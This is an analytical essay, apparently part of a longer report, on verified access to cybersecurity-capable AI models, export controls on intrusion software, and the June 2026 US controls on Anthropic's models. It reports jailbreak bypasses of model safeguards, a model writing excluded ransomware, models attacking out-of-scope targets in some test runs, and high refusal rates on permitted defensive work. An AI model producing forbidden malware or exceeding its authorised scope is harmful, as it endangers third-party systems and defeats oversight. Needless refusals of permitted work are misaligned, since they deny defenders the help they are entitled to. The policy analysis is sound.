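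Honest testers also claim to have permission, so training a model to distrust such claims would not solve the problem. Some models already refuse defenders more often when they mention authorization. Verified access moves the check from the conversation to the account. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares it to know-your-customer rules, which require banks to confirm each customer's identity, learn what that customer normally does and look harder at risky customers.

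*Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) offers one argument for checking who the user is. Any doctor knows how to poison someone, but murderous doctors are rare because their long training also teaches a moral code. AI gives people the ability without the training, so they may never have learned the profession's rules. This is a good reason to ask for professional credentials, but doing so offers little protection against trained attackers such as state hackers.

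### OpenAI's Daybreak program

OpenAI's verified access program, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. OpenAI recommends it for most defensive work, including malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red gives people who write exploits or test systems access to models that OpenAI has trained specially for security.

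OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber, the August model for Daybreak Red, from Sol. It trained the model to get better at skills such as finding unknown flaws and to refuse fewer risky dual-use requests. Researchers had complained that its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, kept refusing such requests. *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (Mascellino, 2026) reported GPT-5.5-Cyber's full release in June.

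OpenAI measured the change with an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits, getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General, with safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

In one example that OpenAI published, a user wants a Mac program that reads a browser's protected cookies without triggering the system's permission prompts. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber helps. The user does not say whose Mac it is or claim to have permission. OpenAI relies on what it knows about the account, including a verified identity and a legal statement about how the customer will use the model. It also monitors use, and since September 2026 it has required hardware security keys for individual accounts,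 which makes a stolen password less useful.

These checks make it harder for a criminal to get access, but they don't show that an approved tester has permission to test a particular target. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that OpenAI also lets companies such as IBM, Accenture and Cisco use the models in their own products and client work. OpenAI depends partly on these companies to know whom they are working for.

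### Trained refusals and external filters

Most of Sol's refusals come from the model itself rather than the filters around it. Daybreak Blue removes those filters without changing the model's weights, and completion rises by only half a percentage point. Sol still refuses about 98 of every 100 requests. OpenAI had to train a different model to reach 95.0% completion.

The filters may still have an effect. If they and the trained refusals stop mostly the same requests, removing either one alone will change little. Testing GPT-5.6-Cyber with Sol's filters switched on would show how much the filters can stop when the model does not refuse, but that comparison is missing. The test also leaves out ordinary defensive work. OpenAI acknowledges that the filters can block such work, so Daybreak Blue may help an incident responder much more than one would expect from the 2.0% figure.

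A completion rate of 95.0% also does not show how good the exploits are. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* interprets the increase as a change in compliance rather than intelligence, and OpenAI's other tests mostly support this. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse at a task that combined finding flaws with reporting them. OpenAI attributes the worse result to reports that were sometimes too short. On a harder test of exploit writing, Sol did best under the standard limit on the number of steps.

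More seriously, the test contains only requests OpenAI wants the model to fulfil. A model that no longer refused any hacking request could score 100%. To show that GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses the right requests, OpenAI would also have to report how often the model refuses to help with ransomware and other work that no customer should get help with. The August announcement has no such figure, and OpenAI released the model without a system card, promising to publish one later.

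Removing a classifier may not be enough to make a model useful for exploit writing. If the model itself was trained to refuse, a security firm has to change the weights. But once the model complies with nearly every advanced request, the firm has to rely much more on controlling who can use it.

### GPT-6 Cyber and the limits of a stated scope

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, 2026, this time with a system card. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes a model that finds and confirms exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that, in a test with tempting targets outside that scope, the model attacked them in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

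Keeping a model within the stated scope reduces the risk that an honest tester's model will attack a system the client never included. It doesn't protect against a dishonest user who sets the scope. If someone without permission names a hospital's gateway as the target, a model that follows the scope perfectly will attack the gateway.

OpenAI restricts who can use GPT-6 Cyber. At launch, only a small group of approved Daybreak Red customers had access, and by default their API requests had to come from approved networks. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used the model to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. This result helps explain OpenAI's caution. Shao also reports that Google has begun to offer vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

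### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Users who need more access can apply to the program, which Anthropic reorganized into three tiers in October 2026. Organizations that secure critical software had been using Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing, which the program absorbed. All three tiers include Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by tier.

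| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Penetration tests, imitating attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Testing critical infrastructure, researching the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
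| Main evidence | Identity or business registration, description of the work | Proof of security testing experience, background checks on staff | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks Red Team Access does not allow |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one proof in its own name, such as a recognized testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and two testers with offensive security certifications. It must also supply a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months. Both kinds of firm must state that they have security controls such as company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network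 traffic.

The Specialized Access tier is for testing systems such as power grids and flight control. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Most power grid operators need help with defence, which the lowest tier already covers, so running a grid is not enough to qualify.

Most of this evidence shows that a firm does security testing, not that a particular client has agreed to a test. Anthropic requires companies and governments that test their own systems to confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. The evidence it lists for testing firms includes no such confirmation.

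Testing firms need a second approval before they can use the program for clients. Anthropic asks how the service works, who operates the model and what customers receive, and a company officer has to sign off. Customers may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and may not prompt the model themselves. The approval covers the service as a whole, so the firm does not have to show Anthropic each new contract. Anthropic's Usage Policy still requires the system owner's permission, which the firm is responsible for obtaining.

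In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or devices, damage in the physical world, election interference and openly malicious requests. Most of these bans are easy to justify, because no client would hire a tester to extort it. The ban on denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable, is harder to justify, because a hospital might legitimately authorize a test of whether its gateway could survive a flood of traffic. Anthropic bans these attacks even with permission, perhaps because they can easily affect other systems on the same network. The program also leaves safeguards outside cybersecurity unchanged, so a verified tester gets no extra help with biology.

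### Blocks that continue after approval

Verification does not guarantee a useful answer. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, July 2026) summarizes complaints from security researchers, partly drawn from TechCrunch interviews. They said that even after approval, the same request could get a detailed answer one day and a shortened answer or a refusal the next, so they spent time rewording requests and defending their work instead of reading code. Anthropic warns approved users to expect some refusals and blocks even on work that their tier allows.

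The safeguards can also allow work they are meant to block. Helton, who does red-team work (imitating attackers to test an organization's defences), ran into a block in April 2026 and joined an earlier version of Anthropic's program within days. The approval excluded ransomware, but Claude Opus 4.7 wrote some anyway. Helton concluded that the exclusion was more of a suggestion than a control, and that the verification had not been very thorough. This is one user's experience, and Anthropic has since changed both the models and the evidence it asks for. Still, loosening the safeguards for legitimate work may also loosen them for work meant to stay forbidden.

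Developers can reply that the technology is improving. OpenAI's increase from 57.3% to 95.0% is a direct response to complaints about refusals. Anthropic admits in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that making safeguards both strong and precise enough is a major challenge. In the meantime, Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises organizations to track how often their models refuse and to plan for refusals. This advice is sensible for a company whose analysts depend on a hosted model in an emergency.

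### Independent researchers

Anthropic allows individuals to apply only for Defense Access. That suits an independent researcher who analyses malware or checks whether a reported flaw is real. But full help with exploit development requires Red Team Access, so individuals can't get it, whatever their experience.

Organizations may warrant different treatment from individuals because a company can check its employees' backgrounds and control their devices, and colleagues may notice if one tester misuses the model. An individual applicant supplies a passport or similar document, and perhaps a live photograph, which confirms who they are but not what they will do with an exploit.

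Still, membership of a company is a rough substitute for trustworthiness. Schneier on Security's argument about professional norms applies as much to a freelance researcher with 20 years' experience as to an employee. Registering a company might not help the freelancer, because a one-person firm can't meet the requirement for two certified testers and would need something like a recent CVE credit in the firm's name. OpenAI's rule is more flexible, since individuals can be approved for both Daybreak tiers, although OpenAI may turn them down.

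### Moving to Chinese open-weight models

Some researchers avoid verification. Antipov reports that Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, believes the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models such as GLM. Attackers can use the same models, so the restrictions may slow defenders without stopping attackers. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* makes this argument about the Hugging Face break-in, where safeguards on commercial models hindered the defenders but not the intruder, who never used such a model.

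The argument is strong for attacks that an open-weight model can already carry out. It is weaker for the most capable hosted models, because keeping criminals away from them gives defenders a head start, if only until open-weight models catch up. WWT acknowledges that a leading model without refusals is an extraordinarily capable attacker. GTG-1002 is also evidence that serious attackers sometimes choose a hosted model, and in that case the developer was able to cut them off.

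Verification can't fix every reason for leaving hosted models. An unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and sending it to an outside company risks a leak. Paolo Stagno, the technical director of Crowdfense, which buys exploits, told interviewers that colleagues use hosted models mainly for reverse engineering and prefer to look for flaws and write exploits on local systems. Verified access may add to this worry, because by default Anthropic requires members of its program to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse. Organizations that already have an exemption can avoid this for internal work, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control.

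### When the model runs on the firm's own machines

OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red* lists fine-tuning as unsupported for GPT-5.6-Cyber, so a firm can't train that model on its past penetration tests. If the firm instead fine-tunes an open-weight model to comply as readily, it takes over OpenAI's job of checking users.

The firm is better placed to do this than OpenAI or Anthropic in one respect, because it has the contracts. After confirming the client's permission, a manager could open a job in the firm's system, list the agreed machines and dates, and give only the assigned testers access to the model. The system could close the job automatically when the contract ends. The firm could also copy other controls from the hosted programs, such as hardware keys and background checks.

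The job record has to come from software that testers can't edit. If a tester types the client's name and contract dates into the prompt, the model still has only an unsupported claim.

These controls protect only the firm's server. An employee who copies the weights can run the model at home with no job records or logs, and nobody outside the firm would be watching for misuse as Anthropic was during GTG-1002. So the firm has to guard the weights at least as carefully as it guards its exploits.

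If the firm publishes the weights, it gives up control over who uses the model. It could train the public version to refuse exploit requests, but the refusals would make the model less useful to honest testers, and others could fine-tune them away. WWT notes that researchers have removed the safeguards from well-known open models in minutes. If the public version still writes exploits, a criminal gets the same help as a tester with a signed contract.

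## How export controls defined intrusion software

Governments had to decide which hacking tools were dangerous long before AI models could write them. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, added tools for "intrusion software" to its control list. The definition depended on what the software does to a computer, not on who runs it or whether the computer's owner has agreed. When the United States tried to implement the controls, security companies and researchers protested that the controls would obstruct ordinary defensive work, and the US did not settle its rules until 2022.

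### Why Wassenaar turned to hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, including the US, Russia, India and most of Europe, but not China or Israel. They agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which they update every December. Each member then writes the changes into its own law, usually by requiring exporters to get a licence rather than by banning exports. The date when members do this can vary by country, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*.

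The 2013 additions responded to commercial spyware. Just Security gives the example of FinFisher, a surveillance product marketed to secret police agencies for installing spyware on people's machines without their knowledge. The drafters wanted to restrict such products and tried to distinguish them from exploits. A surveillance product takes much more labour to build than a single exploit and needs a large system of software to run it.

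### What counts as intrusion software

The definition appears in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022). Software has to meet two conditions:

1. Its developer specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures.
2. It takes or changes data, or it alters the normal course of a program so that the device runs instructions from outside.

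Monitoring tools include antivirus software and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated part of the system. The device can be a computer, a phone or a smart meter.

On a plain reading, the two conditions sort some familiar kinds of software as follows.

| Software | Evades monitoring or defeats protections | Takes or changes data, or runs outside instructions | Intrusion software |
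|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit that gets past a gateway's protections and lets a tester in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ransomware disguised from antivirus software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof of concept that only crashes a program | Usually not | No | No |
| Tool that floods a server with traffic | No | No | No |
| Debugger, which lets a programmer pause and inspect a running program | Sometimes | Sometimes | No, because a note excludes it |

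The export-control definition of intrusion software covers both a tester's exploit and a criminal's ransomware, whether or not the owner gave permission. It excludes a flooding tool, even though such a tool could cut a hospital off from the internet. If a firm used this definition to label harmful requests in its training data, it would teach its model to refuse routine exploit work and to help with some serious attacks.

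The drafters excluded debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and software that protects copyrighted material, evidently because they saw that the conditions were broad. They also excluded software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover their equipment. A program that secretly reports a stolen laptop's location may work much like spyware, so this exclusion depends on who installs the program and why.

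### Controls on the tools around the software

The Wassenaar Arrangement used the term "intrusion software" to describe items on its control list, but did not list intrusion software itself. Its *WA-LIST (14) 2* (2015) contains the original entries.

| Entry | What it covered |
|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems and equipment specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software |
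| 4.D.4 | Software specially designed for the same purposes |
| 4.D.1.a | Software for developing or producing the items above |
| 4.E.1.a | Technology for developing, producing or using them |
| 4.E.1.c | Technology for developing intrusion software |

For a product like FinFisher, the controls covered the software that an agency uses to build the spyware, install it and send it commands, but not the spyware on the victim's phone. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* calls this the main point of the new language. The campaign group thought Britain had tried to protect legitimate security businesses, since the government was spending £860 million over five years to promote the industry. The distinction helps malware analysts, who can send a captured sample to a colleague abroad without exporting a listed item.

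It helps penetration testers much less. A commercial testing product may also generate exploits, deliver them and communicate with the machines they compromise, so it can fall under the same control entries as a police agency's spyware server.

The word "technology" also caused trouble. Wassenaar defines it as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, which can take the form of manuals, training or consulting. The list could therefore cover an explanation of how to write an exploit, even though it did not cover the finished exploit. Access Now, a digital rights group, described the controls as poorly understood, partly because the definition of intrusion software is separate from the entries that use it.

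### The US proposal of 2015

In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a rule to put the entries into US law. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required exporters to get a licence to send the listed items to any country except Canada. Almost the only other exceptions were for exports to the US government or on its behalf.

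BIS said the rule would cover penetration-testing products that use intrusion software to find weaknesses. It also read "technology" to include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

An applicant would have had to describe what the product did, identify components from other companies and, if BIS asked, hand over parts of the source code. The applicant would also have had to disclose any support for rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or for zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed. BIS would normally have refused a licence for a product with either capability. It promised to look favourably on exports to most US-owned companies, to business partners in certain friendly countries and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

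The proposal would have affected several kinds of everyday security work:

- **Penetration-testing tools.** A US company would have needed a licence to sell a testing product to a bank in France. A US tester who carried the product to a client there would have needed one too.
- **Sharing exploits.** A researcher would have needed a licence to send unpublished notes on how to exploit a flaw to a colleague abroad. The same could apply inside the US if the colleague was a foreign national, because US law can treat this as a "deemed export". BIS asked companies how many extra licences of this kind they would need.
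- **Bug bounties.** Many companies pay outsiders who report flaws in their products. A US researcher whose report to a foreign company explained how to exploit a flaw could have needed a licence to send it.

US export rules do not apply to published software and technology. This created a perverse incentive, because a researcher could post an exploit online for everyone, including criminals, without a licence, but might need one to send it privately to the foreign company that could fix the flaw.

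### Who objected and what happened next

BIS received almost 300 comments. Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States* reports that they came from industry and civil society, and many predicted damage to legitimate research and to US security and business. Members of Congress and academics also raised concerns.

In the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), BIS grouped the comments into three main complaints. Many commenters considered the entries too broad and technically inaccurate. Many also thought the licensing burden would be heavy and unnecessary for transactions that improve security. The most serious complaint was that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple legitimate research.

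Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) says that many people in offensive security feared export controls would prevent them from selling their tools. Its author worried more that the controls might stop defenders from reporting flaws across borders or sharing the software that criminals use to control networks of infected machines.

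Much of the trouble came from wording that all the Wassenaar members had agreed on. The US therefore abandoned its own proposal instead of amending it, and went back to the group in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the wording.

### The exemptions of 2017

Wassenaar published the results in December 2017. One change narrowed the entries for systems and software. They had covered anything specially designed for the "operation" of intrusion software or for "communication with" it. The new entries covered "command and control" instead. Security companies had wanted wording that described malicious tools more precisely.

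The most important change was a note that exempts two activities from the controls on technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement defines them by what people do, whom they deal with and why:

| | Vulnerability disclosure | Cyber incident response |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Identifying, reporting, communicating or analysing a flaw | Exchanging necessary information about an incident |
| Recipient or partner | People responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the repair | People responsible for dealing with the incident or coordinating the response |
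| Purpose | Resolving the flaw | Addressing the incident |

A tester who finds a flaw in a hospital's gateway can therefore send the foreign manufacturer a full explanation of how to exploit it. The exemption does not apply if the tester sells the same explanation to a company that collects exploits, because the buyer is not responsible for fixing the gateway.

A further note exempts ordinary software updates, which can resemble intrusion software because they deliver outside instructions to a device. To qualify, an update must run only with the authorization of the system's owner or administrator and must not leave behind intrusion software or a tool for it.

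The members added that governments may still check whether exporters qualify for the exemption for disclosure and incident response. They said this was necessary because of the exemption's "end-use nature". An official cannot tell from a file alone whether someone sent it to get a flaw fixed, so the official may need to see the correspondence.

The exemption covers technology but not tools. A penetration-testing product stays on the list even if every customer uses it for defence, so the US still needed a way to allow most of these exports.

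### The US rule and License Exception ACE

BIS published a new rule in October 2021 and this time received only 12 comments. The rule took effect in March 2022, and BIS revised it that May. It controls the tools and technology but adds License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies export them to most countries without applying for a licence.

The current text is in *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. ACE sorts exports mainly by destination and customer. It is unavailable for the countries under the strictest US controls, for most government customers in a much longer list of countries that the US considers a concern, and for private customers in some of those countries. Banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies get more favourable treatment. ACE also allows exports to private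 customers for vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

An exporter also loses the exception, whatever the destination, if it "knows" or has "reason to know" at the time of export that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or computer systems "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator of the information system".

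Unlike the definition of intrusion software, this test covers both data theft and a flood of traffic that shuts down a server, since each affects a system in one of the three listed ways. It also allows authorized penetration tests, however destructive the technique, but exporters do not have to obtain proof of authorization. A company can use ACE to export to a private customer in France unless it has reason to know that the customer will attack someone without permission.

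Several commenters asked BIS to clarify "reason to know", and one asked whether it was meant to differ from the usual "knowledge" standard. BIS replied in the Federal Register (2022) that the two terms have the same definition and referred exporters to its existing "Know Your Customer" guidance.

The table compares the 2015 proposal with the later rule for exports from the US. It omits products covered by separate encryption rules.

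| Export | 2015 proposal | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished exploit research, sent to a German manufacturer so that it can fix its product | Licence needed | No licence, because this is vulnerability disclosure |
| Penetration-testing product, sold to a French bank for testing its own systems | Licence needed | No licence, because ACE applies |
| The same product, sold to a French company that the seller knows will break into a competitor | Licence needed | Licence needed |
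| The same product, sold to a private security firm in China | Licence needed | Licence needed |

One company objected that under the new rule it would have to check whether bug bounty hunters and other researchers abroad were acting for a government before communicating with them. BIS acknowledged that exporters would sometimes have to do this but kept the requirement, because a government on the restricted list could otherwise get the tools through an intermediary.

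Others considered the definition of vulnerability disclosure too narrow because researchers also share exploits to learn from each other when nobody is fixing a particular flaw. BIS thought much of what they described, such as discussing attackers' techniques, had never been controlled. It left the definitions unchanged and promised further guidance on the scope.

### What changed and what stayed the same

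The negotiators changed the rules around intrusion software but not its definition, so the 2022 list has the same two conditions as the US proposal of 2015. Technical properties still determine which items need attention, but whether an exporter needs a licence now depends in large part on purpose, recipient and authorization.

The export controls are a useful precedent for anyone hoping to separate good exploits from bad ones with a better technical description. Government experts and security companies spent years looking for such a description and did not find one. They improved the wording, for example with the term "command and control", but penetration testers also command compromised machines.

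Technical categories are also easy to manipulate. When BIS revised its rule in 2022, it noticed that an exporter could add encryption to a hacking tool and ship it under a different licence exception, which had no test for unauthorized use. BIS added the test to that exception for code-breaking, network-penetration and automated vulnerability-analysis tools. Exporters could still change a tool's legal category by adding encryption, but they could no longer use the exception if they knew that the customer planned a break-in.

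### Room for spyware sellers

Dishonest exporters can exploit any exemption that depends on purpose by lying about that purpose. Under the 2015 proposal, a spyware company would have had to apply to BIS before almost every foreign sale. Under ACE, the company first decides whether it needs to apply. A seller may avoid asking what a customer intends to do, hoping to claim later that it had no reason to know. Commenters asked BIS for guidance on when an exporter should suspect unauthorized surveillance, but BIS declined to write guidance specific to this industry.

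An American company could also use ACE to supply a private Israeli firm. Israel is on the list of countries whose governments face restrictions, but it is not in either of the groups where ACE restricts private customers. The company could not use ACE if it had reason to know of unauthorized use or if the Israeli firm was acting for a government. Other US restrictions on particular companies might still prevent the sale.

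However, the authorization test is quite strict if exporters apply it honestly. Spyware like FinFisher is usually meant for use on phones without their owners' consent, so a company selling it can hardly claim to believe that the owners will agree. The test has no exception for police with a warrant, so the company would need a licence to sell even to a police force in a friendly country, although the US government could choose to grant one.

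The exemption for vulnerability disclosure is also harder to abuse than it first appears, because the recipient must be responsible for fixing the vulnerability. The list's omission of finished exploits may be a more serious gap, because a company could escape some of the controls by selling an exploit without the systems for delivering it. Spyware makers can also operate from countries outside Wassenaar, or from members that enforce the rules weakly. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) concludes that many difficult problems remain in applying multilateral export controls to offensive security tools.

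A firm that writes rules for its own model faces a similar trade-off. The broad US proposal would have obstructed many legitimate users, like a model with a high rate of false refusals. The later exemptions let those users work but increase the risk of helping someone who lies, which for a model would be false compliance.

### How an exporter differs from a model

An exporter can investigate a buyer before shipping. It has a company name, an address and usually a contract, and it can ask for references or wait a week if something seems wrong. A model usually has only the text of the conversation and answers within seconds or minutes. If a user mentions that the target phone belongs to a former partner, the model has reason to know that the use is unauthorized, but most dishonest users will not reveal this.

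A request with no evidence either way is harder to judge. ACE usually permits an export when there is no reason for suspicion, which is tolerable because the exporter has already had to consider the customer and the destination. If a public chatbot followed the same rule, anyone could get an exploit by leaving out the incriminating details. The operators of GTG-1002 went further and invented a defensive purpose. But requiring proof of permission for every request would turn away nearly all honest testers.

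A testing firm, rather than its model, is the closest equivalent to the exporter because the firm can apply the authorization test when it opens a job. The recipient also matters, and since the model has no information about where a finished exploit goes, the firm would have to control how exploits leave its systems.

The timing of the check also differs. ACE tests what the exporter knows when handing over a finished product, but a model writes new code with every request, and one acting as an agent may come across new machines halfway through a job. The hospital's permission may cover the gateway but not a supplier's server behind it, so a single check at the start would not be enough.

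The control list might apply to the model itself. Entry 4.D.4 covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate intrusion software, and a firm that fine-tunes a model to write exploits has arguably modified it for that purpose. A general-purpose model that can write good exploits fits this wording less well, even if it is far more capable. Wassenaar's definition of software also requires one or more programs, and it is debatable whether a model's weights qualify, since they are numbers that a program uses. When the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, it restricted general-purpose models rather than models a security firm had fine-tuned to write exploits.

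## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to two of its models without a licence. Anthropic responded by shutting both models down worldwide. The department withdrew the order 18 days later and never published a technical definition of what had made the models too dangerous to export.

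### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of organizations for defensive work that same day.

The government was already uneasy about Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

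Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11 and, at their suggestion, to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

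The two sides give different accounts of the next day. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model.

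A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had blocked access for everyone.

### The return of the models

In a June 26 letter, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees. The letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request.

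Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes the terms in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

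Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments. It promised to give the government early access to any model that substantially advances capabilities relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It also promised to tell officials about significant bypasses of safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

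### A letter to one company

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. A listed control, like the Wassenaar entries on tools for intrusion software, publicly describes a type of product and applies to everyone who exports it, so companies can check their own products against it. Anthropic's competitors could not check their models against the letter, even after Bloomberg published it, because it named two models rather than describing a level of capability.

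The letter had two legal bases, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce's regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

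Lawyers doubted that these powers were broad enough to support the letter. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter required a licence for foreign nationals from every country, whatever their occupation. The law firm Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing diversion, but knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

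A more basic question is whether using a hosted model is an export at all. Even a deemed export requires the release of technology to a foreign national, but someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 gets an answer, not the model's weights or source code. Commerce had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and a bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access.

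Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether Commerce might reply that access could eventually give away the technology through distillation, which means training a rival model on a very large number of answers. The essay finds this argument unconvincing, because the rules on releases to foreign nationals exclude finished programs even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from them.

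The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that a model's individual answers could count as controlled technology. This would fit the existing list better, since a detailed explanation of how to develop intrusion software might fall under one of its entries. But Commerce would then have to judge answers one at a time, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves.

The one lawsuit that raised these questions ended without a ruling on them. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case after the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

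### Whether the bypass was dangerous

The government's argument began with Anthropic's own warnings that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for general release. Only safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. He also said that Amodei had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model.

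Officials also had reasons to act quickly. They had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and believed they had proof. Fable 5 was already available to the public. The government could lift a mistaken order within weeks, but a later shutdown could not have undone any attacks by criminals who had learned the technique. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Officials were also worried about China, although Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the bypass.

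Anthropic replied on the day of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the bypass narrow, meaning the bypass unlocked one kind of behaviour rather than a wide range of hacking abilities, and said the flaws shown in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet make a model immune to every bypass. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports a claim by a person close to the company that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

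Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have achieved on harder targets, where Fable 5 might have found flaws that the other models would miss.

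Under Anthropic's own categories, the comparison also justifies only the flaw-finding, not the exploit. By that standard, the one exploit demonstration was a safeguard failure, even if it was harmless.

### "Fix this code"

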